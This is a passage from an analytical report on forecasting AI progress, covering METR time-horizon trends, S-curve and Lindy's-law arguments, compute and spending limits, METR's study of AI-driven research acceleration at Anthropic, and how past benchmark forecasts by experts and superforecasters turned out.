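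- The random walk starts each forecast from the latest value. That works for prices, which economists can observe fairly accurately. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66, so starting from it could shift the whole forecast several-fold. A line fitted to all the models is safer when the latest measurement is this uncertain.
- The time-horizon record covers only seven years, and its faster phase fewer than three.

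In a follow-up study of 51 products, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on experience, meaning the total quantity ever produced. The two did about equally well, because production had usually grown at a steady rate. AI compute has also grown fairly steadily, so a chart of ability against date looks much like a chart of ability against compute. If the growth of compute changed, the two charts would give different forecasts, and past data would offer little help in choosing between them.

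### The S-curve dispute

The random walk assumes that the drift stays the same. Many sceptics instead expect AI progress to follow an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential, passes a turning point and then flattens towards a ceiling.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had also tried S-curves and found that any turning point lay far in the future. The new fit places the turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

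Much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams measured errors. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a twofold error counted equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the time in minutes. Giving GPT-4 eight minutes instead of four would add 16 to their total squared error, while a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes would add nearly 190. Their curve therefore fits the newest models closely and is little affected by the early ones, where the exponential pattern is clearest. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's line, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two methods minimised different kinds of error.

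They also proposed a model in which ability is the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve. One is the basic language model, with a turning point in November 2024. The other is training models to reason step by step, with a turning point in June 2026. The product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for years, because one technology takes off as another levels off. On this view, exponential growth continues only while researchers keep finding equally important new technologies, and past data can't guarantee that they will.

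Ge and colleagues presented this as a plausible alternative, not a refutation of METR. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still describes the goal as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

In May 2026 Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The next model released after the analysis was well above the fitted curve. He agrees that every exponential must eventually flatten, but objects to assuming that it will flatten at the moment someone analyses it. He compares the paper to United Nations projections in which falling birth rates always level off soon, and to official forecasts that repeatedly predicted a stall in solar power growth.

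On an S-curve of this kind, the ceiling is twice the level at the turning point. The best time horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours, which implies a ceiling of around four. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 12 hours. Some of this gap comes from METR's new tasks, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but adjusting for a change of that size still leaves nearly eight hours. By November, public models had reached up to 27 hours on another new set of tasks.

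The two-part model held up longer, because its forecast and METR's line were almost the same until about July 2026. After that its curve flattens, but METR reported in November that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Ge and colleagues could answer that another breakthrough had arrived, and OpenAI's models did start to improve much faster at predicting text after February 2026. But if any continued growth counts as a sign of a new breakthrough, the model cannot help predict when growth will stop.

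Alexander's solar example also contains errors in both directions: official forecasters expected growth to slow sooner than it did, while a simple extrapolation missed the slowdown. Farmer and Lafond extended the past growth of solar energy, as a rough illustration without error estimates, and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2025 solar supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use.

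### Why early data cannot show where a curve bends

A forecaster watching an S-curve from below can't tell how high it will go. Early on, its height is approximately

ceiling × e^(growth rate × (date − date of the turning point))

Suppose a quantity follows an S-curve and at first grows tenfold a year. Making the ceiling ten times as high and the turning point one year later leaves the early values almost unchanged, because the two changes cancel out. The data therefore can't be used to estimate the ceiling and the turning point separately until growth begins to slow. The table compares this S-curve with an exponential.

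| Time relative to the turning point | Shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years before | 1% | 3.6 months |
| 1 year before | 9% | 4.0 months |
| 6 months before | 24% | 4.7 months |
| At the turning point | 50% | 7.2 months |
| 6 months after | 76% | 15 months |
| 1 year after | 91% | 40 months |

Measurement errors easily hide a shortfall of 24%. METR (2026) explained in March that fixing a mistake in its statistical method had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. A correction like that can create or remove the early signs of a bend in the trend. Even at the turning point, the doubling time would be about seven months, the normal pace from 2019 until 2024, so observers might think that progress was merely returning to its old rate.

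*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point with the real data by fitting four curves to the results from METR's enlarged task set: a steady exponential, two kinds of accelerating growth and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave different dates for when a model would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month.

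| Shape of growth | Average forecast date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | |

The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human working times as exact. One of METR's researchers replied that data going back to 2019 would favour the steady exponential or slight acceleration. The author then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

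Forecasters who expect an explosion have the same difficulty as those who expect a plateau. The author also tried a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date, and the data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start. METR (2026) makes a related argument in a January note. An AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential if such an AI is ever built. But there is little data on how growth would accelerate, and forecasts of when such an AI would arrive depend heavily on the form of that acceleration.

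### The Lindy argument

If the data can't show where a trend will bend, Alexander thinks the best starting point is to understand what causes the trend. For example, an engineer could have worked out that ramjets top out at around 3,500 kilometres an hour and predicted that the airspeed record would stop there. For people who don't trust any such model of AI, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

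He gives the example of a traveller who comes across a geyser with a sign saying when it last erupted. An eruption in the next hour is quite likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but very unlikely if it was 100,000 years ago, because the traveller would have had to arrive at the very end of a very long wait.

To turn this into a probability, assume that the observer arrives at a random moment in the life of a trend. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that is seven years old will last at least two more years if its total life is at least nine years, which means that the fraction passed is at most 7/9. The chance of that is 7/9, so the chance that the trend ends sooner is

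1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

In general, a trend of age T ends within x years with probability x ÷ (T + x), so there is a 50% chance that it ends within another T years. Alexander says that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but seven years is the median. The distribution has an infinite mean, because the probability of lasting a very long time falls too slowly for the mean to be finite.

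He counts from 2019, which he calls a somewhat arbitrary start date. The choice matters a lot, as the table shows. The ages are as of May 2026, when he wrote.

| When the trend began | Age | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, with AlexNet | 14 years | 13% | 18% |
| 2017, Alexander's earliest date | 9 years | 18% | 25% |
| 2019, start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 30% |
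| 2024, when time horizons sped up | 2 years | 50% | 60% |
| October 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up | 7 months | 77% | 84% |

Alexander's own rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape. For METR's time horizon that was 2024, so the rule gives a 50% chance that the current pace will end within two years. His figure of 22% makes sense for the looser claim that AI will keep improving quickly, even if the rate changes. Predicting when models will complete month-long tasks requires the stricter claim that the current pace will continue, because the date depends on the pace.

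A trend can also end by speeding up, as happened in both 2024 and 2025. The formula doesn't distinguish speedups from slowdowns.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People analyse AI trends because progress is spectacular, and exponential growth looks most spectacular shortly before it slows. If attention peaks late in a trend's life, the formula understates the chance that the trend is about to end. But progress already looked spectacular in 2023, and anyone who concluded then that the trend must be nearly over was wrong.

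Alexander uses the argument mainly to say that people who deny that AI will reach some alarming level should either offer a model of what will stop it or accept Lindy's law as the default. But even with his preferred start date, Lindy's law gives a 30% chance that the trend will break within three years, which is too high for a confident forecast based on that trend alone.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

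Ge and colleagues admit that they judged their curves on the same data they used to fit them, which favors curves with more adjustable parameters. In April 2026, Epoch AI used a stricter test, in which each curve had to predict results that had not been used to fit it.

Epoch AI applied this method to its own ECI, METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML. After taking the logarithm of the time horizon, it compared eight trend shapes for each measure: one straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that steepen by different amounts.

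The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to an early date, such as January 2024 for the time horizon, and measured how far its predictions were from later results. Then they added the next data point, fitted the curve again and repeated this until they had used all the data. This method, called an expanding window, imitates what a forecaster does as new models appear. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. They also checked whether leaving out any single result changed which curve predicted best.

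On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, one straight line did best. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate of growth.

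The result is better evidence of acceleration than a curve fitted after the fact, but it has limits. None of the five smooth curves could level off, so the test does little to settle the S-curve dispute. Six months is also a short test for a three-year forecast. And researchers could separate reasoning models from other models only after reasoning models appeared in late 2024, so a forecaster earlier that year would not have known to draw a second trend line. Forecasters today face the same problem, because they don't know whether to draw a third.

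### Can twenty data points show a break?

joelbkr is more doubtful that the pace changed in 2024. METR's trend contains only about 20 effective data points, and he argues that this is too few to tell a real break from a noisy continuation of the old line. He lists luck as one of several possible explanations, and adds that it becomes less plausible as more results come in.

Whether he is right depends on the kind of noise. Suppose time horizons doubled every seven months for five years and then every four months for two, so that the pace rose from 1.7 to 3 doublings a year. According to Ge and colleagues, METR reported that its line explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Since time horizons ranged from two seconds to more than two hours, individual models are still scattered around the line by a factor of roughly 1.4. If that scatter is only measurement error,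 20 models are enough to estimate the difference in pace, 1.3 doublings a year, to within about 0.25, and the change is clear.

But if the deviations are lasting shocks, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, a few lucky years can look like a new trend. If the shocks were as large relative to progress as those for transistors or memory chips, the uncertainty in the difference would be between 0.7 and 1.2 doublings a year, so a rise of 1.3 could easily be chance. METR's trend has been smoother than the trends for those products, which favours a real break, but its record is short and may not yet include a large shock.

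Uncertainty about the pace of progress affects forecasts in practice. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast Ajeya Cotra made in early 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours. At the long-run pace, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 40. Cotra was unsure whether the pace had really changed and chose a median of 24 hours.

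METR estimates that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. The whole interval is above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the speedup. But the evidence depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no change in the rate of progress. That explanation no longer fitted once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

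Outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

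## What could slow or speed up the pace

The past pace of AI progress may not continue, because several of its causes could change within three years. Compute may become too expensive to keep growing fivefold a year. AI systems may do enough of the research to speed it up, and companies may choose to slow down.

### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. They also assume that researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by running experiments, and that only the compute available for experiments limits them:

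yearly gain in efficiency ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments raise it, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it. When experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects come into balance and efficiency grows at λ ÷ β times the rate of compute. If training compute grows at the same rate as experimental compute, then

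growth in time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

Here s is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same methods. OpenAI's research compute and METR's time horizons both grew at steady rates up to 2025, which in this model is possible only if s is constant. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fivefold annual growth is about 2.2-fold a year.

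Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members share training methods but differ in compute, to test whether s is constant. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and benchmark, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

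One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. Compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In this forecast, AI's 50% time horizon reaches one month of work in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, the one-month milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend.

The delay is longer at 80% success because AI reaches that milestone later, so more of the growth needed to reach it happens in the slow period. Time horizons at 80% success are about one-fifth as long as at 50%, a gap of 2.3 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the 80% milestone follows the 50% milestone by 16 months, or by 32 months if the growth rate halves in between.

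The finding that halving compute growth would halve time-horizon growth assumes that researchers' time does not limit progress. Adding OpenAI's growing staff to the equation only lowers the reduction from 50% to about 45%. But the model cannot represent AI systems that do research themselves, and Whitfill and colleagues say that it holds only until software progress begins to speed up further software progress.

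The time horizon has also grown much faster than the model's starting trend. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months from the 27 hours METR measured in November 2026, it will reach a month of work (167 hours) about nine and a half months later, well before 2028. The 80% milestone would follow in spring 2028, just as OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. On that path, slower compute would hardly delay either milestone, but it would matter much more if progress at 80% success lags, as it has in work inside OpenAI.

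### How long spending can keep growing

American spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, according to a Bank of Canada staff paper cited in the newsletter Import AI. The paper, *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), estimates that computing capacity grew even faster, more than tripling each year, because newer chips do more per dollar.

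Spending therefore grew about 2.4-fold in each of the two years. At that rate, it would reach roughly $530 billion in 2026, $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $3.1 trillion in 2028, about a tenth of US GDP. These totals include the cost of running models for customers as well as training them. Even so, spending growth will almost certainly slow within three years, though not necessarily within one.

Companies can pay for more compute if their revenue keeps up with the cost. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Growth sped up mainly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total.

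The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that customer revenue has levelled off far below what would justify current spending, and raises the possibility of a market crash and deep cuts in development budgets. Hanson was writing in the autumn, after the months Todd's figures cover, so both could be right. A crash is the main way compute could disrupt even a one-year forecast.

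Longer lead times will also slow growth in compute, according to an Epoch AI article cited by Whitfill and colleagues. Owners must commit money, land and power earlier for larger data centres. Forecasters can therefore predict next year's compute mainly from projects already under construction, but compute three years ahead depends on decisions companies have not yet made.

### METR's study of Anthropic

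The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

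METR estimates that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, based on scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but that 1.3-fold or threefold would not be surprising.

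METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration and guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of it, although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and does not yet make important contributions on its own.

The public evidence for the 80% figure consists largely of interviews and surveys. The Indian Express reports that employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for an earlier model. METR itself warns that such answers are hard to interpret.

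The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure. In July, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If AI writes code as good and as concise as people did, all of METR's economic models imply that researchers' output more than doubled. In one standard model, a researcher who spends half the day on code becomes 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as productive.

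The material Anthropic removed from METR's public report included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access, and one member of the team received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. But METR did criticise Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report from August understated how much progress was accelerating.

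### AI or money?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported less acceleration than Anthropic. In October, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration, even though AI writes most of Google's production code. In November, OpenAI reported only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research, but results from one company out of three are weak support for a claim about the entire field.

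The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but argue that each unit of it now requires more research spending. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises their model, which suggests that new ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend heavily on experiments.

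Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains how the two causes work together. Researchers who can write code for twice as many experiments gain little without the chips to run them, so a company whose staff become faster has a strong reason to buy more research compute. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

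If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. If compute also doubles, the pace of progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44% for AI itself, in line with Tadepalli's estimate of less than half.

The equation also implies that a 2.8-fold gain in labour would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to METR's benchmark result. A 12-fold gain would make it 3.9 times as fast, more than the benchmarks show. The survey answers are therefore probably too high, unless something else is holding research back.

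On Tadepalli's account, continued acceleration needs a growing supply of chips as well as better models. One could argue that AI is still the underlying cause, since the company would not have bought the extra compute without it, but forecasters would still need to consider the chip supply.

Overcoming Bias lists explanations in which help from AI plays an even smaller role, including a one-time jump, saturated benchmarks and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. That shift ends once reinforcement learning uses most of the compute, and the pace would then fall back. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't tell how much these factors contributed.

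### Can the acceleration feed itself?

If AI speeds up research, that research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) shows that the result depends on the strength of each link in this loop. An elasticity measures a link's strength as the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop shows whether the acceleration will die out.

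If the product is 0.5, an improvement that speeds up research by 10% leads to a further gain of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, for a total of about 20%. A product of 0.8 gives a total of about 50%. At 1 or above, the gains no longer shrink from one round to the next, and the acceleration can sustain itself. Wu roughly estimates from existing data that the feedback is not yet that strong but is getting stronger.

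Even if the product stays below 1, small errors in estimating it matter, because raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total gain from the same initial improvement. Wu also points out that AI may get better at optimising the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at most economically valuable work.

Some algorithmic gains appear only when training runs get larger, as with the switch to transformers. If growth in compute slowed, AI researchers could not produce such gains from software alone. Davidson accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growth in compute to inflate the results much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

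METR reported no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would stop progress within the next 12 months, but said its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Some forecasters still changed their dates substantially. thezvi quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, as moving his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. Lifland's revision is larger than the public evidence can support, because it relies on METR's judgement of data that few people have seen.

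### Deliberate delay

Lifland's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Donald Trump opposed it. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the investment company Invesco doubted that the laboratories were serious and expected any effect on investment in computing to be brief.

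The effect of a delay depends on which work stops. Suppose a company waits six weeks before training its next model but continues its other research. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, its methods will be about 13% more efficient when training starts. At Ho's estimate of tenfold, they will be 30% more efficient. The delayed model will therefore be better than one trained six weeks earlier, which makes up for part of the lost time.

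When one company waits, its competitors keep working, so a forecast of the best model from any company hardly changes unless the waiting company would have been first. If every company stopped all research for six weeks, every later milestone would be delayed by six weeks. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon on any date after the pause would be about 23% shorter than it would have been without the pause.

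A long pause could have a larger effect by reducing investment. If investors expected fewer large training runs, companies might order fewer chips and start fewer data centres, so compute would still grow more slowly after research resumed.

### Forecasts for one year and three years ahead

The table starts from METR's 27-hour time horizon at 50% success in November 2026 and applies each change to it. The compute row uses Whitfill and colleagues' rule that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

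| Assumption | November 2027 | November 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours | 28,000 hours (14 working years) |
| Doubling time returns to 7 months at once | 89 hours | 950 hours (about 6 working months) |
| Compute growth halves in January 2028 | 270 hours | 3,300 hours (20 working months) |
| AI help doubles the pace again in November 2027 | 270 hours | 2.8 million hours (1,400 working years) |
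| All companies stop research for six weeks in 2027 | 210 hours | 21,000 hours (over 10 working years) |

The forecast for one year ahead depends most on whether the recent acceleration lasts. A return to the seven-month pace would cut the forecast by a factor of three, while a compute slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect it. A forecaster who gives equal weight to the two paces would therefore expect a time horizon between two weeks and nearly two months of work, with a wider range to allow for errors in the 27-hour starting point.

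Compute growth also matters for a three-year forecast. Halving it from January 2028 cuts the 2029 figure by a factor of about eight, which puts progress 11 months behind the faster trend. A three-year extrapolation means little if AI research speeds itself up. In the row where AI doubles the pace again, the forecast reaches tasks of 1,400 working years. A task that long is a project for a large organisation, and METR has no way to time people on it.

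## How near-term AI forecasts have turned out

Many forecasts of AI progress published since 2021 can now be checked because their target dates have passed. The forecasters include AI researchers, company leaders, members of the public and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics).

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest to forecast the best score any AI system would have on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects; MATH, a set of maths competition problems without answer options; a test of video recognition; and a test of robustness, meaning how well a system recognises pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool it.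 Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than expected and robustness somewhat more slowly.

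Google's Minerva model set the MATH record, 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. If it had come out a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the same forecasts would have been too high. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which made some of them look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, the score Minerva reached after one year.

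Forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023 and listed the improvements he expected. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again missed on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

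Steinhardt got most of the causes right, but forgot that larger models usually train on more text as well. He also changed his mind about experts. In 2022 he thought, based on hallway conversations, that they underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. But when experts had to write down numerical forecasts for a small reward, they did fairly well.

### A tournament that covered more than AI

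Steinhardt's contest covered only AI, so it can't show whether forecasters are too cautious about technology in general. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

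| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

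### The 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores their answers. Most respondents had worked in AI for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

One set of benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025 was good. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, 13 points too low on a test of operating a computer through its screen, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

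The forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a recent month's revenue times twelve) to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the true figure, though, gives only about $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

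### The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry. Superforecasters and a large sample of the public answer the same questions. Todd, a panel member, compared several of the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened by October 2026.

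| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Panel medians | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Experts 14% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
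| Annualised revenue of leading companies | Superforecasters $90 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

The time-horizon medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When it opened, the best measured time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In under three weeks, one model had covered most of the gain that panel members expected over eight months.

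The programming forecast is harder to interpret than its large error suggests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15. Each problem was therefore worth nearly seven points. The top four models until then had solved one problem each, three different problems in total. The question also asked for the best score of any model, which a lucky run can raise but a bad run can't lower.

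Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The tournament results support his ranking of experts above superforecasters, but the time-horizon forecasts don't. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. If time horizons at 80% success are still about a fifth as long as at 50%, METR's 50% figure of 27 hours in November 2026 corresponds to about five and a half hours at 80%. At the recent pace, AI would then pass eight hours in early 2027.

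Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, but by March 2026 she thought her time-horizon forecast for that year was too conservative. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026), she also counts a forecast about video games as already falsified. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, a newer Claude model finished a similar game in about 50 hours.

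### A famous problem in mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November.

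The researchers' median of 2054 still left a small chance of 2026. If the chance is the same every year and reaches 50% after about 30 years, the chance within 21 months is about 4%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In late summer 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems. Their median was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

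Experts with low estimates often argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. AI Impacts found a half-life of 117 years for mathematical conjectures, which would also have supported a low estimate. Others thought performance on competition problems, which people can solve in an afternoon with known techniques, was weak evidence about problems that can take up a career. Some gave a low number because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, so they thought an official result by 2027 was almost impossible however good AI became.

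Experts with high estimates pointed out that mathematical results can be checked, which helps in training AI. They also cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. The statement was a better guide than the historical rate, although the executive had a product to promote and a different company solved one first.

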